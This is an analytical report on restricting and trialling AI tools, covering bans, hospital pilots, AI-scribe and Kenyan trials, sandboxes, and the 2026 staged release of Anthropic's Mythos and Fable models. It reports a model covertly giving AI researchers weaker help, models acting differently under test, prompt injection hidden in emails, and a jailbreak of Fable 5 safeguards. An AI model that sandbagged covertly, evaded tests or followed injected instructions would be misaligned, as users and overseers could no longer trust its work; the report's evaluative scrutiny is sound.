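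ChatGPT was detected in about 12.6% of abstracts by August 2023. According to the paper's summary, use was "7.7% higher" in restricted countries, which is easy to misread as a relative increase. On a rate of 11%, that would be less than one percentage point. The gap was actually 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points in a sample dominated by computing, physics and mathematics. An appendix gives a gap of 7.7 percentage points for biology and medicine when papers are classified by the last author's country. In August 2023 the estimated rate was 22.3% for China, which produced over 80% of the preprints from restricted countries, and 11.1% for countries with legal access.

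The gap took time to appear. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major public competitor, use in biology and medicine was the same in both groups of countries. In the other sample, use was about 2 points lower in restricted countries, but most of that difference is probably measurement error. The share of abstracts the program flagged was already 1.7 points lower in those countries before ChatGPT existed, when nearly all of its detections must have been mistakes.

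Use may be higher in restricted countries for reasons other than the restrictions. Scientists whose first language isn't English, for example, have more to gain from a program that polishes their English. Bao and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and found that use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted ones. But scientists in China may differ from those in Japan or South Korea in other ways, such as the pressure to publish in English.

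The program could also have missed uses other than polishing an abstract, and these may be more common where ChatGPT is legal. Some of the later Chinese use may have involved models other than ChatGPT, since the first major Chinese chatbot opened to the public at the end of August 2023 and the main results run to March 2024. Bao and colleagues point out that the gap already existed by that August.

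Very high compliance with the restrictions is unlikely, although the study cannot show how much Chinese scientists would have used ChatGPT without them. If the restrictions had cut use to a quarter of what it would have been, the observed rate of 22.3% would imply an unrestricted rate of 89%, about eight times the rate in countries with legal access. So well over a quarter of the use probably continued despite the restrictions. That is a poor result for a national block, but a hospital might do better because it can discipline its own staff.

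### Unsanctioned use in hospitals

Surveys of hospital staff show that many use AI, but few of them establish whether that use breaks a rule. *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support* (Carter, 2026) surveyed 1,136 American nurses in June and early July 2026. Of the nurses surveyed, 65.3% reported using generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, for work at least once in the previous year. Asked whether their workplace had a policy on using AI in patient care, 47.0% said yes, 32.5% said no and 20.5% did not know.

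A policy may permit or forbid AI, so these answers do not show how much of the use was unsanctioned. The nurses came from a commercial online panel that pays its members, and the sample had twice the national proportion of managers. Some answers were also inconsistent. Of the 394 nurses who reported no work-related use in the past year, 129 said in answer to another question that they used AI for clinical tasks at least sometimes. The second question did not specify a period, which may explain some of these answers, but 40 of the 129 said they used AI at least weekly.

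Studies also define unsanctioned use differently. *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care* (Petersson, Irgang and colleagues, 2026) counts any clinical use of ChatGPT by Swedish doctors as unauthorized, because ChatGPT has not passed the assessment that European law requires of medical devices. By that standard, a doctor's use can be unauthorized even if the hospital has never mentioned AI. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) instead examines use without the organization's endorsement, which is very different from use despite a ban. Its survey went to all 70 hospitalists at one large American hospital.

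Staff may also break a rule because they have never heard of it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training*, 92% of trainee doctors and medical students did not know, or were unsure, what AI policy their medical school had, and 94% said the same of the health system where they practised. Only 49 of the 347 people invited took part, so the true figures could be quite different. Still, a hospital that bans AI should at least check that its staff know about the ban. But uncertainty about the policy does not always lead to more use. In Carter's survey, nurses who did not know whether there was a policy were less likely to use AI than those who said there was none, after allowing for differences such as role and training.

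Software companies publish more striking figures. Bao and colleagues cite a 2023 page by Salesforce, which sells AI tools to businesses, with the headline claim that more than half of generative AI adopters use unapproved tools at work. The figure covers only adopters, so if a quarter of workers had adopted AI, it would mean about one worker in eight. Security vendors that sell software for detecting unsanctioned use have a reason to make the problem look large, and their customers are companies that were already worried enough to pay for monitoring. Vendors that count visits to chatbot websites also can't tell which visits broke a rule.

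A hospital could get a better figure by asking indirectly. It would give half its staff a list of four ordinary activities and ask how many, but not which, they had done that month. The other half would get the same list with "used an unapproved AI tool for patient work" added. If the first group averaged 2.1 and the second 2.4, about 30% of staff had used such a tool, and nobody would have had to admit it. Repeating the survey after a ban would show whether the share had fallen.

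### Whether an approved tool replaces the others

The break-even share of a quarter is based on the assumption that an approved tool replaces all unsanctioned use. The little evidence available suggests that offering one is not enough to achieve this. Middlebury gave its students free access to Microsoft Copilot, but Contractor and Reyes found that only 10% of students knew this. Under 8% of the students who used AI used Copilot, while 88% used the free version of ChatGPT. However, Middlebury had no college-wide ban on other tools, and better publicity might have increased Copilot use.

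Under 3% of Providence's workforce had tried its private chatbot after about six weeks, and about half of the House's Copilot licences were in use by August 2026. These figures don't measure how many people stopped using other tools, since staff might use the approved tool for routine emails and still put a difficult case into ChatGPT.

If only a share $a$ of the use moves to the approved tool and the rest stays unsanctioned, the harm per 100 uses is $100a + 400(1-a)$. A ban then does less harm if

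$$r < 1 - \tfrac{3}{4}a.$$

| Share of use that moves to the approved tool | Harm per 100 uses | A ban does less harm if the share of use that continues is below |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 25% |
| 75% | 175 | 44% |
| 50% | 250 | 63% |
| 25% | 325 | 81% |
| 8% | 376 | 94% |

If 26% of use would survive a ban, as Middlebury's estimate suggests, the approved tool would have to attract about 99% of all use to keep harm as low as the ban would. If 64% would survive, as the Norwegian estimate suggests, the tool would have to attract about 48%. An approved tool that hardly anyone uses is therefore a weak argument against a ban, even if many people would break the ban.

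An organization can also approve one tool and forbid the rest, as Health New Zealand does. Suppose the approved tool accounts for half of all use and the ban stops three-quarters of the remainder. Of every 100 uses, 50 would then be supervised and 12.5 unsanctioned. If a supervised use does 1 unit of harm and an unsanctioned use does 4, the total harm is 100. A complete ban that left 26% of the use would do slightly more harm, at 104, and would give up most of the benefits. The combination looks good partly because of the assumption that people obey a narrow ban as well as a complete one. They might obey it better because they have an alternative, or worse because they can't see why one chatbot is allowed and another is not.

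A hospital could test whether an approved AI tool replaces unsanctioned use by measuring that use before it introduces the tool and again a few months later. If staff use the approved tool often but unsanctioned use has not fallen, the hospital has added a new use of AI without replacing the old one.

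## What supervised trials can and cannot reveal

An organization can more easily defend approving a tool if it has first tried it with some of its staff. Several large trials of AI at work have reported results, and most measured whether the tool saved time and whether people liked it. The bans mostly addressed other concerns, such as leaked data or false statements, and the trials provide much less evidence about those.

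### Copilot in the British civil service

20,000 staff of 12 British government organizations tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, the paid assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, between September 30 and December 31, 2024. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and that 82% would not want to go back to working without it.

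The 26-minute figure comes from a survey near the end of the trial. Staff picked a range for the time they saved, from under five minutes a day to over an hour, and the analysts averaged the midpoints. Only 7,115 people responded, out of 20,000 licences. If everyone else saved nothing, the average across all licences would be about 9 minutes. That assumption is too pessimistic, but people who had given up on Copilot had little reason to respond. The trial had no comparison group working without Copilot, and nobody counted Copilot's errors.

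One of the 12 organizations, the Department for Work and Pensions, also surveyed staff who did not have Copilot. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), covers 3,549 staff over six months, and Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026) puts the time saved at 19 minutes a day. According to Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*, the department did not allocate licences at random and had no measurements from before the trial. Copilot users may therefore have already differed from non-users when the trial began.

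The most sceptical evaluation is the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). The department gave out 1,000 licences and asked the holders to keep a diary of every use of Copilot for a week. It analysed 300 of these diaries, and 72% of the people who kept them said they were satisfied. It also watched a few staff do set tasks with or without Copilot, and an analyst marked the results without knowing which had been produced with it.

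| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with Copilot (out of 5) | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Only 11 people took part in these sessions, so differences in skill could explain much of the results. But the results suggest that surveys can mislead. People who kept diaries thought Copilot saved them more than half an hour each time they analysed data, while the people under observation were slower with it and made more mistakes. The slides took much less time with Copilot but were much less accurate, and they would look like a success in a survey that covered only time.

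The department found no robust evidence that the time saved had made anyone more productive, though it had collected little data on the question. Microsoft's usage figures also make large savings seem unlikely. The department's licence holders used Copilot an average of 72 times in 63 working days. If they were typical of the 20,000, each use would have to save more than 20 minutes to add up to the 26 minutes a day.

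Among the diary keepers, 22% had noticed Copilot presenting false or misleading information as fact, and 43% had not. Some of the 43% may have seen false statements and believed them. Both this evaluation and the cross-government one rely on what staff said about security, but a user might never know about a leak. Some interviewees had not read the security guidance. A department that had banned Copilot for fear of losing confidential data would find little reason in either evaluation to lift the ban.

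### AI scribes in American clinics

The first randomized trials of AI scribes appeared in 2025. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes one at UCLA Health in California, which randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual way of writing notes. Over two months, physicians with a scribe called Nabla cut the time they spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX showed no significant change. The savings were 23 seconds a note for Nabla and 5 for DAX, according to EMARKETER's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study*. They were so small partly because physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits.

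The trial measured accuracy by surveying the physicians, who reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally" and reported one mild adverse event. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on seconds saved, because physicians cannot report errors they missed in the drafts.

Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, randomly divided 66 practitioners in Wisconsin into three groups that started using an AI scribe at different times, so that those still waiting served as a comparison. The share with high work exhaustion fell from 56% to 35%, and time spent on notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Professional fulfilment, the other main outcome, did not rise significantly, according to Consultant360.

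Afshar and Baumann's team also had an AI model score 7,966 notes for accuracy, and the average was 4.44 out of 5. The scores varied enough that the average could easily be this high even if a small number of notes were dangerous. A hospital worried about wrong drugs therefore needs a count of the dangerous notes, checked against recordings.

The health system has since extended the scribe to 556 clinicians. Over the same period, the number of clinicians using remote human scribes fell from 250 to 35, which saved $4.4 million. That is a benefit of the trial, but it also makes the decision harder to reverse.

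### Fewer errors but no clear gain for patients

The most informative trials come from Kenya, because researchers there measured errors and later measured patient outcomes. Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training and a one-year internship see most of the patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red signal but may ignore the advice.

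Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied nearly 40,000 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers. Physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. Clinical officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or one fewer in every 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. All of those who answered a survey said the tool had improved their care. In follow-up calls, however, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

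The Gates Foundation funded the second trial, whose main outcome was patients' health, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, as they report in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

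Those raw percentages slightly favour the control group, but the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and only 9% of the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the estimate favours the AI group by five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A small benefit is therefore possible, but a large one is unlikely.

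One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led staff to find an infant's heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Such cases are a good reason to want the tool, but reporters are less likely to hear about alerts that led to pointless tests. Only a comparison between groups with and without the tool can show whether the good cases outnumber the bad ones.

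Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review the safety of 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. The experts judged 11 unsafe and another 31 somewhat unsafe. The two groups had 33 serious adverse events in total, including six deaths, and independent reviewers attributed none of them to the tool.

Live use also exposed a fault that testing had missed. When many clinical officers used AI Consult at once, its answers arrived too late to be useful. Korom and colleagues report that Penda discovered this only by sending people to watch the officers work, and then rewrote the software to answer in under three seconds on average.

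### Trials that ended with a refusal

Some organizations have rejected a tool after trying it. Bruce (2026) reports in *The pilot we killed* that Nebraska Medicine, an American hospital system, dropped an AI tool for its cancer registry, the database of its cancer cases, after accuracy levelled off near 80%. If a fifth of the entries are wrong and nobody knows which, staff have to check all of them, so the tool may save very little work. The hospital had chosen a measure on which the tool could fail, and it acted on the result.

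Baptist Health in Florida stopped using an AI guide that told patients where to seek care. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25* reports that in 90% of cases the guide suggested urgent or emergency care when a more suitable option was available. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, but a few dozen cases are enough to reveal a fault that common.

At John Muir Health in California, some pilots had poor adoption or fell short of projections, and the hospital kept them because the vendors were still improving the products. This may turn out well, but almost any vendor can promise improvement, so a hospital that continues a pilot for this reason needs to set a deadline for the improvement.

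When hospitals stop using an AI tool, the reason is seldom danger to patients. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) describes hospitals dropping tools that patients ignored or that Epic, a large supplier of medical records software, had made redundant. A trial reveals such problems quickly because they affect nearly every use.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose instead that a trial ends without a single harmful event. If each use independently carries a probability $p$ of harm, the chance of $n$ clean uses in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

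$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A trial with no harmful event in $n$ uses rules out, with 95% confidence, any rate of harm above about $3/n$.

After 300 uses without a harmful event, a hospital can rule out harm rates above 1%. If the true rate were higher, a trial of this size would have produced at least one harmful event more than 95% of the time. To rule out rates above one in a million, the hospital would need three million uses without a harmful event. Penda's clinics see just over 1,000 patients a day, so they would take about eight years to reach that number.

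Penda's early check shows how little a short clean record means. Before the 2025 study, its staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult. They could assess 99 of them and found no unsafe advice, which rules out only rates above 3%. In the 2025 study, reviewers judged 1.1% of the advice they assessed to be unsafe. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one covers a newer version and only red alerts. But if the rate had been 1.1% from the start, the first review would have had a one in three chance of finding no unsafe advice.

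The larger trial found no attributed harm among the 4,693 patients in its AI group. Under the same rule, this result excludes only harm rates above about 1 in 1,560. A system used on 1,000 patients a day with a rate just below that limit would still harm more than 200 people a year.

If one harmful event occurs, the limit rises to about $4.7/n$. UCLA's physicians used the scribes in roughly 15,000 visits and reported one adverse event, so the trial rules out rates above about 1 in 3,200, but only for harms that a physician would notice and report.

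If staff miss some harms, the effective number of uses in the trial falls in proportion. If they catch one harm in ten, 300 uses with no observed harm provide only as much evidence as 30 fully monitored uses, and rule out only harm rates above 10%. Repeated use by the same doctors also weakens the result. Suppose the 300 notes come from ten doctors with 30 notes each, and that errors in the same doctor's notes have a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because some doctors speak less clearly than others. The notes then contain about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the highest rate that the trial cannot rule out rises from 1% to about 4%.

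Even these figures are optimistic for harms that also happen without AI. A wrong drug in a note can be traced to the scribe, but some patients will go to hospital whether or not their clinical officer has a tool, so the trial has to detect a difference between two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious events from 4 to 5 per 1,000 patients, it would need about 70,000 patients in each group. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events could take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend their trial.

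Whether a clean record is enough depends on the rate of serious errors the hospital could accept. A record of 300 clean notes is useful if the hospital could tolerate one serious error in 100 notes, but it should hardly affect the decision if the hospital could tolerate only one in 10,000.

### Harms that more users would not reveal

Enrolling more patients helps a trial detect rare harms, but even a trial of a million patients will miss a harm that takes two years to appear if it ends sooner. The Kenyan trial followed patients for 14 days, and UCLA's lasted two months. Agweyu and colleagues raise the possibility that clinicians who rely on AI for long enough will lose some of their skill.

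The early evidence from Penda suggests the opposite. Over the 11 weeks of the 2025 study, the share of visits in which a clinical officer's first entries triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35%. The officers may have been learning better medicine, or only what to type to avoid an alert. A clinic could find out by switching the tool off for a randomly chosen week each year and having physicians rate the records from that week. If the officers did worse than before the tool arrived, the clinic would have a reason to limit their use of it, and would have learned this while they could still practise without it.

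Some harms depend on how many people use a system at once. Penda's slow answers are a mild example, and others would be harder to fix. The Department for Business and Trade found that people did some work with Copilot that they would not otherwise have done. If a thousand people each write a few extra documents, their colleagues may hardly notice, but if every civil servant did so, reading the documents might take up much of the time saved in writing. A trial confined to a small share of staff would not show this effect. To learn about such effects, an organization has to give the tool to a whole office or school and compare it with others that don't have the tool.

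Trials also leave out people who want to do harm. Copilot can retrieve any document that its user is allowed to open, so an attacker might hide instructions in an email and hope that Copilot follows them when it summarizes the message. Three months of ordinary use by 20,000 honest civil servants provides almost no evidence about this danger. The rule of three does not apply, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random. An attacker who discovers the one message in a billion that would make a system leak a file can send it every day, even though ordinary users may never write it.

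Organizations can hire people to attack the system before real attackers do. Such a test reveals much more about misuse than a pilot does, but if the testers fail, this shows only that they could not break the system in the time they had. Some frontier models may also behave differently because they detect signs of a test.

### Different users and a different product

People in a trial usually want to take part. Wisconsin's practitioners had to be willing to use the scribe, and most of the Department for Business and Trade's licences went to volunteers. The department assigned the other 30% at random to correct for this, but those people returned only 18% of the diaries. Respondents in the two groups were equally satisfied, which is mildly reassuring, although it rests on about 54 diaries from people who had not volunteered.

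Users' keenness affects how much time a tool saves. A study of five American institutions compared more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* reports that clinicians who used a scribe in over half of their visits had three times the reduction in documentation time, but only 32% of users used it that often. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* puts the reduction across all users at 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours. A hospital that recruits its most enthusiastic doctors for a trial and then buys licences for everyone should expect a smaller benefit than the trial found.

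The effect on safety is harder to predict. Enthusiasts may know a tool's weaknesses better than colleagues who are required to use it, or they may trust it too much. A hospital can find out by offering the tool to a random sample of all its doctors and checking the notes of everyone in the sample, including those who seldom use it.

AI products can also change before a trial is published. Agweyu and colleagues tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and OpenAI had released several newer models by the time their results appeared in the summer of 2026. The researchers describe the results as a benchmark for a particular time.

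In Wisconsin, the researchers watched for unannounced updates by checking every two weeks for sudden shifts in how clinicians used the scribe and how long their notes took, and found none. These measures would catch an update that made the scribe slow or annoying, but might miss one that made it leave out a drug allergy slightly more often, since doctors who didn't notice would keep working at the same speed. A hospital could guard against this by keeping a few hundred recorded consultations with agreed correct notes and running them through the scribe after every update.

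### Official sandboxes

Regulators have set up sandboxes partly to address questions that no single hospital or company can settle. The UK's medicines regulator opened its sandbox, the AI Airlock, in 2024, beginning with a handful of medical products. The pilot examined how a manufacturer should test a language model for invented statements, how a tool should explain its predictions to doctors, and how to detect a decline in a product's performance after sale.

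The Airlock's results are therefore mainly about methods and gaps in the rules. They can help a regulator decide what evidence to demand, which is useful when no agreed test exists. They do not provide a rate of harm for any product, and taking part does not mean a product has been approved. A hospital that sees the Airlock in a vendor's brochure should still ask how many real patients the product has been used on and who checked the results.

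The EU AI Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, in which a company develops and tests an AI system for a limited time under a national authority's supervision. The company and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority can suspend the work if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce. A company that follows the plan in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, but it remains liable for any damage it causes to others.

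The Act originally gave governments until August 2, 2026 to have a sandbox running, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to extend this to August 2027. Most of the sandboxes' findings are therefore still to come, and some may stay private. When a company finishes its time in a sandbox, the authority writes a report on what the company did and learned, but may publish it only if the company agrees. A company whose product did badly has good reason to refuse, and hospitals could then repeat the trial on their own patients without knowing about the failure. National authorities must also publish annual reports on their sandboxes, which may partly make up for this.

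## How frontier models were held back in 2026

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to write fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could not undo any of these releases, because it had published the weights.

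The companies that held back models in 2026 kept control of the weights, so they could withdraw a model after releasing it. Their main worry was that the new models were very good at finding security flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, a skill that helps people who repair software as well as those who attack it.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks of internal use, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

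Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long. It therefore gave Mythos Preview to organizations that maintain important software, so that they could repair that software first. Eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, joined this effort, which Anthropic called Project Glasswing. More than 40 other organizations also received access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use.

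Glasswing was a staged release, but only partly a supervised trial. Anthropic capped the number of users, could cut any of them off, and promised to report publicly within 90 days. But it named no result that would end the project, and its condition for a wider release had little to do with what the partners found. Anthropic wanted safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs, and planned to try them first on a less capable model. The partners were repairing their own software, so their work could not show what criminals would do with Mythos Preview.

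The model was useful to defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on May 22, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model. Mozilla has reported its own figure, but the total of 10,000 comes only from Anthropic.

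Anthropic already knew from internal testing that Mythos Preview could find flaws, but it learned how slowly they would be fixed only after reporting them to other people. It had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. By May 22 it had told maintainers about roughly 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

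Part of this delay was to be expected after only a few weeks, but the later figures are not much better. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives an early count of 1,596 flaws of every severity reported to maintainers, with 97 fixed. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public ledger after almost five months. By then about 2,500 of 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer, and the ledger listed 202 as fixed. The share of reported flaws that had been fixed had risen only from 6% to 8%. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, which would make the share about 17%. Garrity, whose employer sells data on software flaws, could not reconcile the two figures.

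The model also rated flaws as more serious than they were. Security firms, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated as serious. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were serious. Garrity reports that, among findings in the ledger rated by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. If partners relied on the model's ratings to reach their count of 10,000, that count is probably too high as well.

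These corrections don't make Glasswing a failure. A thousand confirmed serious flaws in widely used software is a lot, and partners can repair their own code without waiting for a volunteer. But if the model was held back so that defenders could fix flaws first, success is much better measured by flaws fixed than by flaws found, and the published figures for fixes are poor.

### Who had access

The group of users grew quickly. On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an expansion to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements before it got access.

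The US government's say in who joined was not clearly defined. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the administration approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad. It cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked it to. The longer list still damaged officials' trust in Anthropic, which mattered a good deal in June.

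*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that a few members of a private online chat group accessed Mythos Preview without authorization on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from what it knew of Anthropic's earlier practices. The group reportedly kept using the model for about two weeks, though not for attacks. Anthropic said it was investigating and, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

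Access was limited to 50 organizations, but a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed thought that thousands of people at those organizations probably had it. If 3,000 people did, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of letting in an outsider, carelessly or on purpose, the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%. Internal testing of the model could not have revealed this risk, because it depended on contractors and passwords, not on the model's behavior.

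The losses from the delay are hard to estimate. The public had no model of this class for 63 days, from April 7 to June 9. Anthropic reports that the payments company Stripe later used the public version to make, in one day, a change across its code that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A few weeks without such a tool could be expensive, but Anthropic presumably chose the example because it was impressive.

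Defenders outside Glasswing could still use weaker models, so without Mythos Preview they lost only the difference between what they could do with it and what they could do with the next best model. In three weeks, customers of a security product running on Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, patched over 2,100 flaws. The customers were fixing their own code, which was easier than getting volunteers to fix theirs, and Anthropic does not say how serious the flaws were.

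### Three days on the market

On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient. As late as June 2, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built the safeguards needed for a general release. A week later, it called its new safeguards robust enough. Perhaps the last tests finished in between, but outsiders could not tell what had changed because there was no published standard for "robust enough".

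Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to Glasswing partners. The main difference was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. If a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user was told. Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. Most people would seldom notice the safeguards, but a biologist might run into them every day, because most biology requests went to Opus 4.8.

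Before the release, Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks entirely. It hoped to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they succeeded. To help catch them, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days.

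Public use quickly revealed a different kind of problem. Anthropic had mentioned in a technical document that the model would give people building frontier models less effective help without telling them. The outcry led Anthropic to apologize and promise to make the restriction visible, according to *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The reversal took two days. Testers looking for jailbreaks had little reason to ask whether customers would accept a hidden safeguard.

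The other problem was that researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a Glasswing partner, found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They told Anthropic, and on June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury secretary. The next day, according to Herrera and Nolan, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models. That evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls that required Anthropic to get the government's permission before giving any foreigner access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

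The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But export law treats giving a foreigner access to a technology as an export, even inside the United States, and the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, which made the order in effect a ban with no stated end date.

### What the government feared and what Anthropic disputed

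Reuters reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the danger that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. An official told Axios that the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another official, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. According to the same report, Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

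If that was true, the public had access to what Anthropic had called too dangerous to release, and an emergency ban was easy to defend. Anthropic denied it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, described a narrow jailbreak that had turned up a few minor flaws, all already known. The company complained that the letter gave no details of the danger, and warned that the same standard would stop almost every new model from any developer.

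Officials thought Anthropic had dismissed their concerns, but a source close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can be willing to fix a model but not to withdraw it.

Anthropic later published more of its evidence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). By its account, Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tested on writing the demonstration code could do so, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

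This is a good argument that the outputs in Amazon's report were not dangerous. An attacker could have got them from another model, so taking Fable 5 offline did not keep them out of reach. The argument is less convincing about the jailbreak itself, because if the flaws were easy to find, weaker models would find them whether or not the technique could also unlock Fable 5's rarer abilities. Testing whether it could would mean trying the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to that class of model, but does not describe such a test.

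Anthropic's view has some outside support. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, examined the safeguards from before and after the order. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers considered both sets "extraordinarily strong". This is the company's summary, so it deserves less weight than a report from CAISI would.

The summary, if accurate, raises a question about the basis for the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked who had done the evaluation, Kessler pointed to CAISI. He also said that such a letter did not need the review by other departments that an export licence does. Perhaps CAISI was worried on June 12 and changed its mind after testing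 the model properly. In that case the order was an understandable precaution, but the testing settled the matter, and it might have taken a few days if the government and Anthropic had planned for it before the release.

### A filter for one technique

To fix the problem, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure comes only from the company and covers one technique, not jailbreaks of Fable 5 in general. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and even a 1% chance of success per attempt adds up over 100 attempts. Anthropic responds that whatever gets through lacks the detail to help an attacker, and someone who tries 100 times is also easier to notice.

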